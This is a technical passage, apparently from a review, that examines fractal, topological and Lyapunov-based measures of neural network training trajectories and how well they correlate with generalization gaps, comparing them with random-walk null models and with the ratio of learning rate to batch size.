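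Researchers continue to report such correlations. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) reports that another fractal dimension of training predicts generalization better than older measures, such as the size of the weights, on three image datasets. Outperforming those measures is a weaker test than outperforming the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

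### What a random walk gives

Tan and colleagues suspect that the learning rate influences the dimension because it shapes the path the points come from. The calculations below make this more precise using simple null models of idealized paths, not measurements on networks.

If a point moves through a space with very many dimensions by independent random steps of typical length $s$, with no preferred direction, the steps are nearly at right angles to each other. Their squared lengths therefore add up, and the distance between two positions $k$ steps apart is almost exactly $s\sqrt{k}$. With 10,000 equally active directions, this distance varies by less than 1 per cent.

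Suppose we draw $n$ points at random from a walk of $K$ steps and join them with the shortest tree. For any three points, the link between the earliest and the latest is longer than either of the other two, so the tree joins the points in order of time. As with coloured noise, each link spans about $K/n$ steps, so the total length is about $s\sqrt{Kn}$ and the estimated dimension is two. Random gaps multiply the length by a constant of about 0.89, which doesn't change the estimate.

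The result doesn't depend on step length or the number of weights. Birdal and colleagues slightly overestimated the dimension in their calibration test, which included this case, and part of the error may come from the sampling. As the subsets grow from 1,000 points to all 5,000, the gaps become equal and the total length grows a little faster than $\sqrt n$, which gives an estimate of about 2.2 for a pure random walk.

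Steady drift instead gives a dimension of one. If the point moves a distance $v$ in the same direction at every step, the tree is a straight line of length about $vK$ for any number of sampled points, so the slope is zero. A path that combines drift and random steps has a dimension between one and two. The dimension is $4/3$ at the separation where both contribute equally to the squared distance.

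### A pull towards a minimum

Weights near a minimum do not wander freely, because the loss pulls them back. If the loss has the same curvature $h$ in every direction and the learning rate is $\eta$, a training step is

$$x_t=(1-a)\,x_{t-1}+\text{noise},\qquad a=\eta h.$$

This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise discussed earlier for measured signals. The pull takes about $\tau=1/a$ steps, called the relaxation time, to remove most of the effect of an earlier position. Once the weights have settled, the squared distance between positions $k$ steps apart is proportional to $1-e^{-k/\tau}$. It grows at first as in a random walk, then levels off.

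Let $u$ be the average gap between sampled points divided by the relaxation time. If the points are evenly spaced in time, the total length of the tree is proportional to $n\sqrt{1-e^{-u}}$, and because $u$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the estimated dimension is

$$d=\frac{2\,(e^{u}-1)}{u}.$$

Random subsets give lower values when $u$ is large, because some of their points are still close together in time.

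| Gap / relaxation time ($u$) | Dimension, even spacing | Dimension, random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 6.8 |

Weights that jitter in a smooth bowl can therefore give any dimension estimate above two, even without fractal structure. The estimate depends on subset size as well as on the network, because larger subsets have smaller gaps.

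This model could explain why the dimensions Birdal and colleagues found for LeNet-5 rose with the learning rate, but not why they rose only from 3.2 to 4.2, unless the curvature fell as the learning rate rose. A higher learning rate shortens the relaxation time and raises $u$. The learning rate rose tenfold in that experiment, but the change from 3.2 to 4.2 requires $u$ to rise less than twofold.

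### Where the grid does not fit

For the MNIST networks of Tan and colleagues, even the direction of the model's prediction is wrong. The model predicts that the dimension rises with the learning rate and does not depend on the batch size, because a smaller batch only lengthens the random steps, which multiplies every distance by the same factor. For the seven-layer network, the generalization gap had a granulated coefficient of 0.88 with the dimension based on ordinary distance and −0.91 with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Each coefficient comes from comparisons in which only one setting changes, so both can be this strong only if the dimension decreased with the learning rate and increased with the batch size. The same reasoning applies to AlexNet with ordinary distance. Only the loss-based dimension of AlexNet, which is high at high learning rates, fits the model.

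Oscillation may explain the mismatch. If $a$ is between one and two, each step takes the weights past the minimum to the other side. Positions two steps apart are then closer together than successive ones, so the tree joins points on the same side. The estimate is highest at $a=1$ and falls back towards two as $a$ approaches two, so it can decrease as the learning rate rises. Tuci, Korkmaz and Şimşekli (2026) write in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* that training at large learning rates is often oscillatory and chaotic. Oscillation would not explain the effect of the batch size.

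Uneven steps might explain that. Once a classifier labels every training image correctly, most batches barely move the weights, but an occasional batch with a difficult image moves them a lot. A path that barely moves between rare jumps gives an estimate between one and two. Larger batches average over more images, which makes the steps more even and brings the estimate closer to two. This explanation resembles the heavy-tailed theory of Şimşekli and colleagues, but it is a guess until someone compares the step sizes across the grid.

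### How real training paths move

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, compared real training paths with random walks directly. Researchers often draw a training path along its first two principal axes, and because these capture most of the variance, the path appears to be nearly flat. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a random walk has the same property. In the limit of many steps and many more dimensions, the share of variance along the $k$-th axis is

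$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

which is 61 per cent for the first axis and 15 per cent for the second. The participation ratio of a random walk through a space of unlimited dimension is therefore only 2.5. The path also traces smooth, regular curves when drawn along any two of these axes, although every step is random.

They then trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet for 150,000 steps, and recorded 1,500 successive steps at the beginning, middle and end. Because the full weight vectors were too large to analyse, they projected them onto 30,000 random directions. The variances along the axes generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first axis had a much larger share than expected, especially at the end. This pattern suggests a random walk with a strong drift, for which the tree estimator would give a value between one and two.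 By the middle of training, the trajectory of a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 instead looked more like a random walk with a restoring pull.

They also explain why a pull toward the minimum is hard to notice in a large network. A walk that starts at the minimum moves freely for about $1/(a(2-a))$ steps, or 50 steps for $a=0.01$, and then wanders at a roughly constant distance from the minimum without ever returning to it. If the curvature differs between directions, the flattest ones come to dominate the motion, because the pull has not yet stopped the walk there. However, they compared only the variances and the plotted curves, which different processes can share, so the match does not establish that training is a random walk.

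The tree estimate depends on how the distance between two positions grows with the number of steps between them. Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, measured this for a 14-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 1,024. Within windows of 1,000 steps, they averaged the squared distance over all pairs of positions the same number of steps apart. Late in training, at a learning rate of 0.1, this average grew as the number of steps to the power 0.78, compared with a power of one for a random walk. A power of 0.78 corresponds to a tree dimension of about 2.6. At a learning rate of 0.001, the power was two early in training, which means straight motion and a dimension of one. But the network was still far from converged at that learning rate, whereas every network in Tan and colleagues' grid had converged.

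In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues resumed training five ImageNet classifiers that had already converged. Their steps stayed nearly constant in size, and the networks kept moving further from where they had resumed. The fractal theory requires the path to fill in a fixed set, which a path that keeps moving away does not do.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) also report slow motion in *Almost Bayesian*, where they model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They fitted the distance from the starting point to a power of time. The exponent is one half for a random walk, and its inverse is called the walk dimension.

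| Network | Exponent | Walk dimension |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| TinyLlama-15M (language) | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| ResNet18, ResNet34 (images) | 0.004 | 250 |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The values for the language models, measured over 1,000 further training steps after convergence, are all below the dimensions of 3.2 to 4.2 that Birdal and colleagues reported for LeNet-5. The values for the image classifiers do not measure how rough the path is. Hennick and De Baerdemacker first trained new output layers with Adam, then switched to SGD at a learning rate of 0.00001. They seem to have counted distance from the start of the Adam phase, so the small SGD steps barely changed the total. If so, an exponent near zero means that the weights had already moved far before the SGD phase began, and their positions within that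 phase could still be arranged like a random walk.

With Adam instead of SGD, the exponents for the three language models were 0.57, 0.31 and 0.39. Changing only the optimizer can therefore move the implied dimension for the same network from 3.0 to 1.8. In separate MNIST experiments, the learning rate was also clearly correlated with how quickly the weights spread.

Older measurements disagree too. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares two studies from 2017. Hu and colleagues found that distance grew like the square root of time, while Hoffer and colleagues found that it grew only like the logarithm. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring at different stages of training. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) divides the length of the path by the net distance covered in a sliding window of 20 epochs, rather than computing a single number for the whole run. This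 ratio is close to one when the weights move straight ahead and higher when they wind.

Testing the null models directly would require no further training runs. The 5,000 recorded steps of each network in the grid are enough to compute the average distance between positions at every separation in time. If the tree joins points mostly in order of time, these distances determine its length for any subset size, and therefore the estimated dimension. Where the predicted and estimated dimensions agree, the PH dimension adds no information beyond the curve of these distances, and researchers could report the curve itself, as Theiler advised for measured signals.

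## Measures that avoid estimating a fractal limit

A finite list of weight settings has dimension zero, and any higher estimate depends on the range of distances the analyst chooses. Since 2024, researchers have tried two ways to avoid this problem. One approach puts a finite quantity, such as the length of the shortest tree connecting the weight settings, directly into the bound on the generalization gap. The other calculates a dimension from the training rule itself, as chaos researchers do when they know a system's equations.

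### The tree instead of its slope

The PH dimension comes from how fast the tree's total length grows with the number of points. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, keep the tree and drop the growth rate. If the shortest tree joining the recorded weights has links $e$ of length $|e|$, the $\alpha$-weighted lifetime sum is

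$$E_\alpha=\sum_{e}|e|^\alpha .$$

For three points at the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the shortest tree connecting them uses the sides of length 3 and 4, so $E_1=7$ and $E_{1/2}=\sqrt3+\sqrt4\approx3.7$. With $\alpha=0$, the sum counts the links, so $E_0=2$.

For a loss between 0 and $B$, $n$ training examples and any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, the largest gap along the trajectory is, with probability at least $1-\zeta$, no more than

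$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+K E_\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}},\qquad K=2\left(\frac{2L\sqrt n}{B}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

$L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the chosen distance between weights, and $I_\infty$ is the mutual-information term from the earlier bounds.

The first term again comes from counting balls. Let $P$ be the largest number of trajectory points that are all more than $\delta$ apart. Balls of radius $\delta$ around such a set of $P$ points cover the whole trajectory. Walking along the full tree and back covers a distance of $2E_1$, and taking shortcuts between the $P$ points gives a path of at most that length. The path has $P-1$ links, each longer than $\delta$, so $(P-1)\delta\le 2E_1$ and $P\le 1+2E_1/\delta$. Setting $\delta=B/(2L\sqrt n)$ gives $P\le 1+KE_1$. No step takes a limit, so the bound holds for a run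 of any length.

The tree has little effect on the bound, however. With 50,000 examples and $B=L=1$, a tree of length 10 contributes 0.038 and a tree of length 20 contributes 0.040. Counting 5,000 recorded settings, as before, gives 0.037. The theorem therefore cannot explain why one network's gap is several percentage points larger than another's, so a strong correlation between tree length and gap needs another explanation.

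### Positive magnitude

Their second measure counts how many points are effectively distinct at a given scale $s$. Each point $a$ gets a weight $\beta(a)$, and the weights solve the equations

$$\sum_b e^{-s\,\rho(a,b)}\beta(b)=1\quad\text{for every point }a,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance. The magnitude is the sum of the weights. For the triangle it is 1.03 at $s=0.01$, 1.28 at $s=0.1$ and 2.86 at $s=1$. From far away the three points look like one, and close up they look like three.

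In larger sets, some weights can be negative. Positive magnitude leaves those out, because Andreeva and colleagues could prove a bound for the sum of the positive weights alone. In that bound, $\tfrac{2}{s}\log \mathrm{PMag}(LsW)+sB^2/n$ replaces the first two terms, where $W$ is the trajectory. Setting $s=\sqrt n$ makes the bound shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. They also tried $s=0.01$, which has no special role in the theory, and the correlations were usually weaker.

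Choosing $s$ means choosing a scale, so one of the earlier difficulties remains. It is milder here because the user states the scale and does not claim that the value holds at smaller distances.

### Correlations for transformers and graph networks

Andreeva and colleagues took networks that already fitted their training data and trained each for another 5,000 steps with Adam, at six learning rates and six batch sizes. They used vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two graph networks, which process data as nodes and links, on MNIST digits converted to graphs. They calculated the gap as the worst test error along the trajectory minus the final training error.

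The table shows granulated Kendall coefficients for distances based on the training loss. In each pair, the first number comes from varying only the learning rate and the second from varying only the batch size.

| Network and data | PH dimension | Lifetime sum $E_1$ | Positive magnitude, $s=\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93, −0.67 | 0.95, 0.67 | 0.91, 0.67 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69, −0.47 | 0.69, 0.47 | 0.69, 0.47 |
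| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.28, −0.26 | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.59, 0.46 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.15, 0.07 | 0.48, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.97 |

The new measures' correlations have the right sign everywhere, while the PH dimension's have the wrong sign for both transformers when the batch size varies. Over the whole grid, the Kendall coefficients ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 for the lifetime sum and from −0.35 to 0.61 for the PH dimension.

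The repeated numbers are suspicious, though. For Swin, all three measures have a coefficient of 0.69 when the learning rate varies, and either 0.47 or −0.47 when the batch size varies. For ViT, nine of the 18 combinations of measure and distance that Andreeva and colleagues tested have a learning-rate coefficient of 0.95. A measure that rises with every increase in the learning rate must have the same coefficient as the learning rate itself, and one that always falls has that coefficient with the sign reversed. Many of these measures probably just rise or fall with the learning rate or batch size.

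The shortest tree joining the recorded points of a training run cannot be longer than the sum of the step lengths, because the training path already joins those points. For a random walk in many dimensions, the two lengths are equal. Under plain SGD, a step's length is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so its step length depends mostly on the learning rate.

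Distances based on the loss are less direct. When the batch size varied, the lifetime sum for ViT had a coefficient of 0.67 with the loss distance and −0.31 with ordinary distance. Part of that difference may come from the random projections that Andreeva and colleagues used to store the transformers' weights. They did not compare any measure with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which did better than the PH dimension for image classifiers in tests by Tan and colleagues.

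### A stability constant instead of mutual information

The bounds above still contain $I_\infty$, which nobody can calculate for a real network. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replaced it with the stability constant $\beta_n$ described earlier, which reflects how much a single training example matters. Their argument works with blocks of $J$ examples and bounds the expected largest gap by

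$$2\,\mathrm{Rad}_J+2J\beta_n .$$

$\mathrm{Rad}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best weight setting on the trajectory can match random signs on $J$ fresh examples. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt J$, while the second term grows with $J$. The two balance at about $J=\beta_n^{-2/3}$, which gives the rate $\beta_n^{1/3}$.

They could then evaluate the whole bound numerically, which no earlier work on training trajectories had done. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and GraphSAGE on the MNIST graphs for 500 further steps. To estimate $\beta_n$, they replaced 50 training examples, trained again, and matched each set of weights on one trajectory with the set on the other that had the most similar losses on 500 held-out examples. In each pair below, the first number is for a batch size of 64 and the second for 128.

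| Network | Learning rate | $\beta_n\times10^4$ | Largest gap (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.0001 | 4.7, 5.5 | 10.2, 12.8 | 104, 105 |
| ViT | 0.00001 | 2.2, 2.2 | 7.2, 6.4 | 68, 69 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.0001 | 2.6, 2.6 | 5.5, 5.2 | 76, 76 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.00001 | 0.6, 0.8 | 4.6, 4.8 | 48, 49 |

Most of the bounds are below 100 per cent, so they are not vacuous. The published values correspond to blocks of 50 to 250 examples, and the same formula gives tighter bounds, between 35 and 72 per cent, with the best block length.

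But this calculation does not use the shape of the trajectory. It bounds $\mathrm{Rad}_J$ by $\sqrt{2\log T/J}$, where $T=500$ is the number of steps, so a tight cluster and a long winding path with equal $\beta_n$ would give the same result. The estimate of $\beta_n$ is also optimistic, as Tuci and colleagues acknowledge, because the definition requires the worst case over all possible examples. And the bound applies to the average over training sets, not to a particular run.

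They note that a smaller $\beta_n$ goes with a smaller gap. This is true when the learning rate changes, but when the two batch sizes are compared, the more stable network, with the smaller $\beta_n$, has the smaller gap in only two of four cases.

A second experiment varied the number of training examples along with the learning rate and batch size. The relationship between lifetime sum and gap became steeper with more examples, as the theory predicts. But the correlation weakened, especially for GraphSAGE, perhaps because larger training sets are harder to fit fully.

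### Diffusion models

In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025) tested the same measures on networks that generate images by removing noise in small steps. Here the gap is the difference in denoising error between training images and new ones. They trained the networks using Adam with different learning rates and batch sizes. On photographs of butterflies and flowers, the lifetime sum and positive magnitude both had a strong positive correlation with the gap. On MNIST, positive magnitude still correlated fairly well with the gap, but the lifetime sum gave mixed results, which they attribute to networks that had not converged.

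They also tried a quantity that takes much less computation, the average squared gradient over the last 200 steps multiplied by the batch size. It behaved very much like the lifetime sum, as one would expect if the tree mostly reflects how far the weights move at each step. If so, the gradients contain most of the useful information and there is no need to compute a tree.

### Dimension from rates of separation

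Chaos researchers can also get a dimension from Lyapunov exponents, without counting neighbours. If two copies of a system start in almost the same state and the distance between them grows like $e^{\lambda t}$, then $\lambda$ is a Lyapunov exponent. A system with many variables has one exponent per direction, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and the sum of the first $k$ is the growth rate of $k$-dimensional volumes.

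Let $j$ be the largest number for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j$ is not negative. The Lyapunov or Kaplan–Yorke dimension is

$$D=j+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}.$$

The formula comes from covering a stretched ball. After time $t$, a small ball of radius $r$ becomes an ellipsoid with half-axes $re^{\lambda_i t}$. Covering it with balls of radius $re^{\lambda_{j+1}t}$ takes about $\prod_{i\le j}e^{(\lambda_i-\lambda_{j+1})t}$ balls. $D$ is the logarithm of this number divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the radius has shrunk.

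The Lorenz system has Lyapunov exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.6. Areas grow and volumes shrink, so $D=2+0.9/14.6\approx2.06$. For a system that settles into a repeating cycle, the largest exponent is zero and the rest are negative, so $D$ is exactly 1. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports a largest exponent of zero in a network trained to produce a sine wave.

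Kaplan and Yorke conjectured that $D$ equals the information dimension, a fractal dimension that accounts for how often the system visits each region. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) treats this as a conjecture and uses $D$ itself as a measure of the attractor's dimension.

The equations of training are known exactly, unlike those behind an ice core record, so Lyapunov exponents can in principle be computed from them. Measuring the exponents by training two copies of a network and tracking the distance between them brings back the problem of scale. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) points out that the starting distance cannot be infinitesimal, so the separation reaches the size of the attractor in finite time. Computing the exponents from derivatives of the training equations avoids this problem.

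### The sharpness dimension

A plain gradient step moves the weights from $w$ to $w-\eta\nabla\hat R(w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Along a direction where the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has eigenvalue $a$, the step multiplies a small displacement of the weights by $1-\eta a$. The eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction, so displacements grow where the curvature is negative or above $2/\eta$. Training at large learning rates often keeps the highest curvature near or above $2/\eta$ while the loss continues to fall, a regime called the edge of stability.

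In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci and colleagues apply the Kaplan–Yorke formula to these stretching factors. They define

$$\lambda_k=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w}\ln\sigma_k(w)\Big],$$

where $\sigma_k(w)$ is the $k$-th largest stretching factor of one training step at $w$. The average is over random batches, and the supremum is over the attractor, the set on which the weights settle for a given sequence of batches. The sharpness dimension is $D$ computed from these $\lambda_k$. Because it uses the worst stretching anywhere on the attractor, it is an upper limit on the attractor's box dimension.

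Here is an example with five weights and $\eta=0.1$, so the threshold $2/\eta$ is 20.

| Curvature $a$ | Stretching factor | Logarithm | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.501 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.298 |

The sum is still positive after four directions, so the sharpness dimension is $4+0.395/0.693=4.57$.

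Adding a thousand more weights with zero curvature raises the result to 1,004.57, because flat directions count in full even if the weights never move along them. This matters for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, because Tuci and colleagues found that most of its curvatures are close to zero.

Their bound on the largest gap over the attractor is

$$2L\delta+2B\sqrt{\frac{4D\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{CB^2}{\sqrt n},$$

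where $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ has to be smaller than some threshold that the theorem does not specify. With 60,000 examples, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is below 1 only if $D$ is under about 800. The mutual-information term is still there, although a second version of the theorem uses the stability constant instead. The proof also assumes that a training step is twice differentiable, which is not true of networks with ReLU activations, including the ones in their first experiment.

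### What the sharpness dimension predicted

That experiment used a three-layer network with 12,960 weights, trained on MNIST at five learning rates and five batch sizes. Neither version of the PH dimension captured the gap, and the lifetime sums correlated weakly with it. The sharpness dimension did best, while the largest stretching factor alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap. The sharpness dimension's advantage was smaller in a five-layer network with 278,800 weights. It had the highest Kendall coefficient over the whole grid, but the PH dimension of the last 5,000 training steps had slightly higher granulated coefficients.

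They next followed small networks that grokked addition modulo 97, with 100 checkpoints per run. The sharpness dimension dropped steeply when accuracy on new cases jumped. In one run it rose during the slow improvement before the jump and again after the jump, while the other measures fell steadily.

Such correlations within a run need caution, since any two quantities that change during training will correlate. For this reason, *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), which applies persistent homology to changing weights, does not treat isolated large correlations as discoveries or causal links.

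For GPT-2 trained from scratch on a small collection of Wikipedia text, versions of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across three training methods. Under one of these methods, AdamW (a variant of Adam), the largest curvature had a strong negative correlation with the gap. But the formula $1-\eta a$ describes plain gradient steps, and AdamW rescales every weight's update, so the sharpness dimension computed for AdamW is not the dimension of its attractor. Tuci and colleagues leave the extension to such methods for future work.

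Every stretching factor contains $\eta$, so the measure also depends on the learning rate by definition. This dependence alone could produce a correlation over a grid of learning rates. Granulated coefficients, which compare runs that differ in one setting at a time, do not remove the problem.

### What it costs

An exact calculation needs the entire Hessian. Storing it takes less than a gigabyte for the 12,960 weights of the smallest network but would take about 60 petabytes for GPT-2, and the time to decompose it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Tuci and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of curvatures from products of the Hessian with random vectors, using 500 runs of 100 products each for the smallest network. The method also saves a great deal of storage because it does not need a recorded trajectory.

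The measure does require precision near zero curvature, where most directions lie. Across GPT-2's 124 million directions, an average error of one millionth in the logarithm changes the running sum by 124, while a direction that each step stretches by 50% contributes only 0.4. Tuci and colleagues also evaluate the Hessian at a single weight setting near the end of training, whereas the definition takes the worst case over the whole attractor.

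### A Fourier measure that is a tail index

*Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* returns to the heavy-tailed noise that Şimşekli and colleagues studied. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each weight's values in successive passes through the data, and fits a stable distribution to these changes. Stable distributions are a family that includes the bell curve and has heavy tails otherwise. The squared size of the fitted distribution's Fourier transform at frequency $u$ is

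$$|\phi(u)|^2=e^{-2|\sigma u|^{\alpha}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the distribution. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line whose slope is $\alpha$. The "dimension" is thus the tail index of the fit, and the Fourier step only reads back a number that the fit already contains. Treating it as the dimension of the training path still requires the heavy-tailed model.

The measure's Kendall coefficients with the gap were 0.680 on CIFAR-10, 0.672 on SVHN and 0.551 on MNIST. The paper describes these as the highest on all three, but its table gives 0.676 on SVHN for a measure based on the distance of the weights from the origin. On MNIST the next-highest coefficient was 0.546, for a measure of how flat the loss is. The coefficients were higher when the paper's measure used deeper layers. The paper compares its measure with 27 others, but the learning rate and batch size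 are not among them.

### Which checks still apply

Some of the checks from the chaos literature don't apply to measures that avoid the fractal limit, and others change. For example, the lifetime sum needs no calibration because it is computed exactly from the recorded points, not estimated. But it grows with the number of points, so comparisons are valid only between runs with the same number of recorded steps. The table covers the five checks for each measure, plus a last row on how far studies have controlled for learning rate and batch size.

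| Check | Lifetime sum, positive magnitude | Sharpness dimension | Fourier measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough points | Same number of recorded steps in every run | Enough random vectors and batches | Enough weight changes to fit the tails |
| Plateau over scales | No longer applies, but magnitude depends on $s$ | No longer applies, but one setting stands for the attractor | The fit must hold for small and large changes |
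| No pairs close only in time | No longer needed for the bound; such pairs make $E_1$ a path length | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| Null model | Still needed: a random walk with the same step lengths | Still needed: a smooth bowl with the same learning rate | Still needed: simulated noise with light tails |
| Calibration | No longer applies | Still needed: a system with a known attractor | Still needed: simulated data with a known tail index |
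| Control for learning rate and batch size | One setting varied at a time | One setting varied at a time | None |
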